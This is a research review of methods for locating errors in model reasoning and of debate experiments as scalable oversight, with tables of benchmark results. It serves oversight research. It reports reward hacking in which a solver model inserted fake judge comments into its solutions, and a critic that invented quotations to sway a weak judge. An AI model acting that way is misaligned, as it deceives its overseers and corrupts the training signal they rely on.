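A checker may miss a false step and then reject a valid later step that depends on it. In the calendar argument, the claim that 1900 was a leap year looks fine to anyone who knows only that leap years are divisible by 4. Three steps later, the argument puts 1 January 1901 on a Wednesday, but a calendar shows a Tuesday. Someone reading forward would naturally blame that step, although it follows from its inputs. Perfect local checks would have caught the leap-year error and accepted the Wednesday step. Real checkers miss some faults and tend to reject a claim they know is false without considering whether it follows from the earlier steps.

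Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method called PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) that uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. Divide the solution into blocks, and ask a language model whether the problem and the earlier blocks support each one.
2. If they do, ask whether the block is a valid basis for the next one. If it isn't, split the two blocks into smaller steps and check them again.
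3. Treat the earliest block that still fails as the place where the error becomes visible.
4. List up to five blocks where the error may have started, including that one.
5. Rewrite each block on the list, test whether the new version fits what comes before and after it, and use the results to choose the likeliest origin.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with three other methods on 400 solutions to school word problems and 450 pieces of medical reasoning, some with planted errors. The table gives averages over four models, all much weaker than today's best.

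| Method | School problems: right step named | School problems: sound solutions passed | Medical: right step named | Medical: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution at once | 65% | 91% | 25% | 78% |
| Check each step against its own inputs | 67% | 83% | 26% | 81% |
| Check blocks in order, looking only backwards | 72% | 95% | 26% | 77% |
| PRO | 74% | 93% | 37% | 70% |

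On the medical reasoning, PRO located 11 percentage points more of the errors than checking blocks in order, but it passed 8 points fewer of the sound solutions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from reporting errors more often. On the school problems, the gain and the loss were each about 2 points, and with one of the four models PRO located no more errors than the method that looks only backwards.

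PRO's advantage grew with the length of the reasoning, as it should if late-appearing errors are the problem. On a structured arithmetic task, PRO scored 98% and the backward-looking method 99% at the smallest size, but at the largest size PRO scored 57% and the backward-looking method 47%. With one model, PRO located 68% of the errors in the school problems. This fell to 59% without the test against the following block and to 45% without the final choice among candidates, which was worse than leaving out all three of PRO's additions (56%).

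The rewriting test may sometimes count against the step where the error began. If PRO correctly changes "1900 was a leap year" to "1900 was not a leap year", the next step, that 1900 had 366 days, no longer follows. The test Zhu, Lai and colleagues use avoids this because the model redoes every step after the one it replaces, but that takes much more computation.

### Benchmarks for mathematical solutions

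ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models can find the first error in solutions to problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. It is now too easy to be a good test of whether a strong model can notice an error. When Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, tested seven models on it without reference answers, each model was right more than 90% of the time about whether a solution contained an error. Scores for naming the exact step were lower, between 72% and 85%. Wu and colleagues think the benchmark is easy partly because its solutions come from models that did no extended reasoning and made elementary mistakes.

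*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a model can't do well by only comparing final answers. In the original 2025 tests, GPT-5 was the best at naming the first error, with a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. Its score rose to 76.7% when it judged every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 66.1%, perhaps because the model read each step more closely.

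Weaker models accepted almost every step as correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls this being under-critical and distinguishes it from rejecting sound solutions and from naming the wrong step in flawed ones. Being under-critical lowers the balanced F1 score, which combines a model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones and is close to zero if either accuracy is. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

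The newest Hard2Verify scores are from *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026). These scores measure how well a model judges every step, not how often it names the first error. The table lists them beside the 2025 scores for the same task. With the "detailed" prompt, the model must describe each error, rate its severity and give evidence for it.

| Model | Prompt | Balanced F1 for judging each step |
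|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Detailed | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 73.7 |
| Five models together, including GPT-5.4 | Detailed | 84.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b together | Detailed | 82.3 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 with the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below its predecessor with a different prompt, so the prompt may matter as much as the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these scores are of little use in predicting how well those would do.

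Judging every step is also a more forgiving test than naming the first error. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 5 and every later step depends on it, so Hard2Verify counts steps 5 to 10 as wrong. A model that rejects only steps 7 to 10 judges eight of the ten steps correctly but puts the first error in the wrong place. GPT-5's balanced F1 was 85.8 for judging each step and 69.7 for naming the first error directly.

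The last two rows of the table show the gain from combining several readings of a solution. A single copy of gpt-oss-120b scored at most 69.3, but three copies that discussed the solution reached 82.3, at about a sixth of the price of running Claude Opus 4.6 once. A majority vote on each step didn't work, because the copies seldom flagged the same steps. If each copy has a 40% chance of catching a given error, at least two of three independent copies will catch it only 35% of the time, but at least one will catch it 78% of the time. Pooling all the copies' findings worked about as well as having them discuss the solution. Similarly, in Hard2Verify's own experiments, majority votes over as many as 16 quick readings barely helped gpt-oss-20b, while letting it reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71.

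### Finding the error by sampling completions

Model developers want to locate errors because the usual training signal for reasoning is coarse. In reinforcement learning based on final answers, the model tries a problem many times, and training makes the solutions that reach the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If a solution has 99 good steps and one bad step that leads to a wrong answer, training treats all 100 steps as failures.

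Human labels for each step are expensive, so Luo and colleagues automated the search in 2024 with a method called OmegaPRM. It bisects a solution that has a wrong answer. A model completes the solution several times from the midpoint, and a program compares the final answers with the known correct one. If any answer matches, the method treats the first half as correct. With eight completions at each midpoint, finding the error in a 100-step solution takes about 56 completions, compared with 800 for testing after every step. The results can then be used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of new solutions.

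This test can fail in both directions. A strong model may recover from a false step, making a flawed beginning look sound. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed working on a school mathematics problem, with the final answer removed, and told them to follow the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer about 70% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b about 20% of the time. If each of eight completions independently had a 70% chance of recovering, all eight would fail in only about one case in 15,000. Completions of the same working probably aren't independent, so all eight would fail more often than this, but a test that passes any beginning with one successful completion would still often move past the error and search the wrong half.

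On very hard problems, a sound beginning can look false because the model can't finish it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attempt 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed to solve in 128 tries. They cut its failed solutions off just before what it judged to be the first error and sampled 32 completions of each. At least one completion was right for 31 of the problems. When they left the faulty step in, the number was 29. If the model had placed the errors correctly, sampling would have wrongly rejected about 90% of the sound beginnings and could hardly have told the two situations apart. (Yang and colleagues also report an average success rate of 0.07% in both conditions. That is too low to fit these counts, since one success on each of 29 problems would already be 0.27%.)

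A process reward model trained on labels from sampled completions learns to predict whether a step could still lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, whose training labels combined sampled completions with another model's judgements, scored 78.3 at naming the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

### Training on expert labels and on repairs

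Wu and colleagues made human labelling cheaper by shortening what the experts had to read. Their system, OPV, first has a language model summarize a long chain of reasoning, dropping dead ends and repeated calculations. The summary leaves out most of the exploratory reasoning, which had caused the most disagreement among the annotators in the physics study. A second model then names the first false step in the summary.

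Wu and colleagues chose solutions for the experts to label by running the second model on each one several times and picking mostly those on which its verdicts varied. The experts labelled more than 40,000 solutions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received the highest reward for naming the exact faulty step, and less the further its answer was from that step. It received a penalty if it was wrong about whether the solution contained an error.

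Without reference answers, OPV correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 83% of the time on a separate set of 2,200 labelled solutions, compared with 75% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. When the models also had to identify the exact faulty step, they scored 72% and 61% respectively. With reference answers, OPV's score on this stricter test rose to 79%.

Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set whose compilers had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700. Experts agreed with 44 of the 50 flags they examined, which suggests that about 7% of the solutions reached an accepted answer through faulty reasoning. In two of the other six cases, the solution was fine but its summary had introduced a gap. A summary could presumably also leave out an error in the solution.

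In Intervention Training (InT), Yang and colleagues give a model its own failed solution and a correct reference solution, then ask it to find the first error and write one step to replace it. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens (words or parts of words), while a full solution averages nearly 7,000. On a set of 334 hard problems, continuing from the replacement step led to at least one right answer on 80, compared with 29 when continuing from the faulty step. When the model wrote replacements without a reference solution, the number was 47.

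They first trained the model to reproduce the sound beginning followed by the replacement step, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The training set contained 1,076 problems on which a replacement had led to at least one right answer.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Copying reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
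| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and InT added about 3 points to the average. The 2-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, was measured on only 40 problems. Training the model to copy complete reference solutions left it worse than it started. Yang and colleagues suggest that those solutions are too unlike the model's own writing, whereas InT keeps the model's correct steps and changes only one step.

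Telling a model what is wrong, as well as where, may also help. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions in which other models had found errors. Of the original solutions, 58% had reached the right answer. The retries were right 71% of the time when the model saw only the locations of the supposed errors, and 76% of the time when it also saw a description and severity for each. The model got a second attempt in both cases, so the comparison shows the value of the added detail but not how much the locations helped by themselves.

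## What experiments with debating models show

Most debate experiments record whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether anyone found the faulty step. As with single monitors, verdicts can improve without anyone getting better at finding the fault. Some early successes with language models hardly depended on finding faults, because the judge had to answer questions about a passage without seeing it, and a debater could help just by quoting the right lines. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. In their own experiments, as in most from 2026, no such text is hidden from the judge.

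### Gains in the final verdict

Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which one model proposed a solution and a second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree. Both argued for their view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. For comparison, the same judges evaluated solutions that the proposer defended without a critic, an arrangement known as consultancy.

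The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
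| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

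Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so we can't tell from five pairings whether debate helped because of these two conditions or just because of general ability.

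Removing the second round of speeches made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts with and without it agreed 94–99% of the time. In theory, later rounds narrow a dispute to one step, but these debates succeeded entirely because of the critic's first message, not by narrowing the dispute.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns. The paper proposes an alternative, disagreement resolution, in which the models looked for the crux (the premise or inference behind their disagreement) and either could adopt the other's answer. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

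| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Each model argues separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judges did about as well as they would have by tossing a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did better, but on average slightly worse than always taking the stronger model's answer. The judge also had little effect on the result, because the models nearly always came to agree and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, but two dishonest models could presumably agree on a falsehood just as easily.

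People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Five experiments with 507 people varied the format and the number of judges. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but stayed roughly the same when people were given only one side (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When groups combined their answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debates were about facts, such as whether a market for supersonic aircraft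 existed in the 1970s, so the judges had no derivation to search for a faulty step.

### Training a solver against a critic

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which compared debate with consultancy, tested only models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers based the rewards on its verdicts and used the true answers only to measure progress. In the comparison run, they trained Alice against the same judge without Bob.

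Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising but her accuracy eventually fell. This is a sign of reward hacking, which means learning to please the judge without doing the task well. She began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

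With Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because in a subject with no answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. But a limit of 150 words also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

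Kenton and colleagues made the judge very weak by preventing it from reasoning privately and keeping its visible response under 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached in debates before the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including in training, even though they added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

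### Whether the critic found the fault

In the programming debates, critics sometimes gave an input on which the proposed program would fail. Such an input refutes the program, so the judge can reject it without learning which line is wrong, however confusing the proposer's defence is. Elasky and colleagues measured whether critics agreed with right solutions and disagreed with wrong ones, but not whether their objections identified the true fault.

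In the mathematics training, Bob learned to point to skipped steps and unjustified claims in Alice's solutions, and to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems. With the weakened judge, he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or accusing Alice of misreading the question. These descriptions come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, because Kenton and colleagues had no expert labels of the faulty steps.

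Alice could improve even when Bob's objections were false. In one experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him, yet Alice learned to solve the problems about as accurately as when neither player was told to mislead. A rise in the solver's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the critic is finding real faults.

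The rule for deciding the winner also made locating a fault less useful. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if her reasoning contained an error. After finding an error, the judge might therefore still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. Judging the reasoning instead would avoid this, but the researchers would need a way to tell whether those verdicts were correct.

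A critic that can recognize a wrong solution may still fail to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic, Bob, on the true answers, it became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

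The crux in disagreement resolution is the closest thing to a named faulty step. But Jiang and colleagues scored final answers, so two models could discuss the wrong crux and still get full credit for agreeing on the right answer.

To measure localization in a debate, researchers need solutions in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of such solutions for this purpose.

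| Collection | Contents | Usable samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written solutions to medical questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and expert-written flawed solutions to science questions | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written correct and flawed solutions in mathematics | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 |
| CELS | Solutions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, labelled sentence by sentence | 372, with 4,022 sentences |

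Recchia and colleagues score a model's verdict separately from its account of the error. Another model compares that account with the expert's. One test uses only arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about why. A judge who saw such an argument could reach the correct verdict without learning anything true about the fault.

They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, and found enough variation for the weaker ones to judge the stronger ones. They also suggest using the annotations to investigate why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. The judge might be missing real flaws that the critic points out, or the debaters might be inventing flaws because the truth no longer gives them much advantage.

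### Testing for obfuscated arguments

The CELS solutions average 10 to 13 sentences, depending on the subject. A flaw in one of them can be hard to recognize, but a critic can easily read every sentence. The debates were also short. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, and the mathematics critic could read Alice's whole visible solution. These experiments therefore didn't create the conditions for an obfuscated argument.

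Most of these experiments also used free-form debate, in which the debaters don't have to divide claims into subclaims. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) focus on this form in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

In mid-2025, in the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that follow-up work on oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, so researchers had not examined it in enough detail. He wanted more experiments with people and datasets designed to probe such arguments.

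Barnes recommended using well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and defining success as getting the right answer with very high reliability. If researchers aim instead for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, they need many examples, so each one has to be shallow and take little effort. Irving agreed, and said this high standard set Barnes's own experiments apart from some later ones.

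The 2026 improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still too unreliable to depend on. Barnes's design, which uses a few careful debates, is better suited to finding out how debate fails than to certifying that it works. The physics debates by Barnes and Christiano revealed a failure that averages would have hidden, but a few debates can't establish high reliability. Ten correct verdicts out of ten are still compatible with a judge who is right only 75% of the time, and it would take about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the judge is right at least 99% of the time.

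Pfau suggested a dataset for studying a related question, how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The judge would decide whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so looking for mathematical errors wouldn't be enough. The honest debater would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

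Guan and Hou (2026) came closest to a direct test in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained models with a version of prover-estimator debate. Both roles used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and the questions were about passages that often ran to several thousand words. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, and much stronger models judged the last claim.

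Guan and Hou report that the training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale doesn't fully explain the failure, and that an incentive to be honest doesn't guarantee that training will find an honest strategy. Their warning is fair, because the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't supply a practical way to train Bob.

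However, the experiment is weak evidence about the protocol itself. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas its goal in the original game is to minimize the prover's reward. To represent stability, they took a majority vote over several checks of the last claim. This makes the verdict on that claim more reliable, but it doesn't stop a conclusion from depending on every subclaim.

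There appears to be no published experiment in which trained models debate long arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Such an experiment would need pairs of arguments that look alike, one sound and one flawed, and debaters who know which conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. The experimenters could plant the flaw themselves so that they know where it is.
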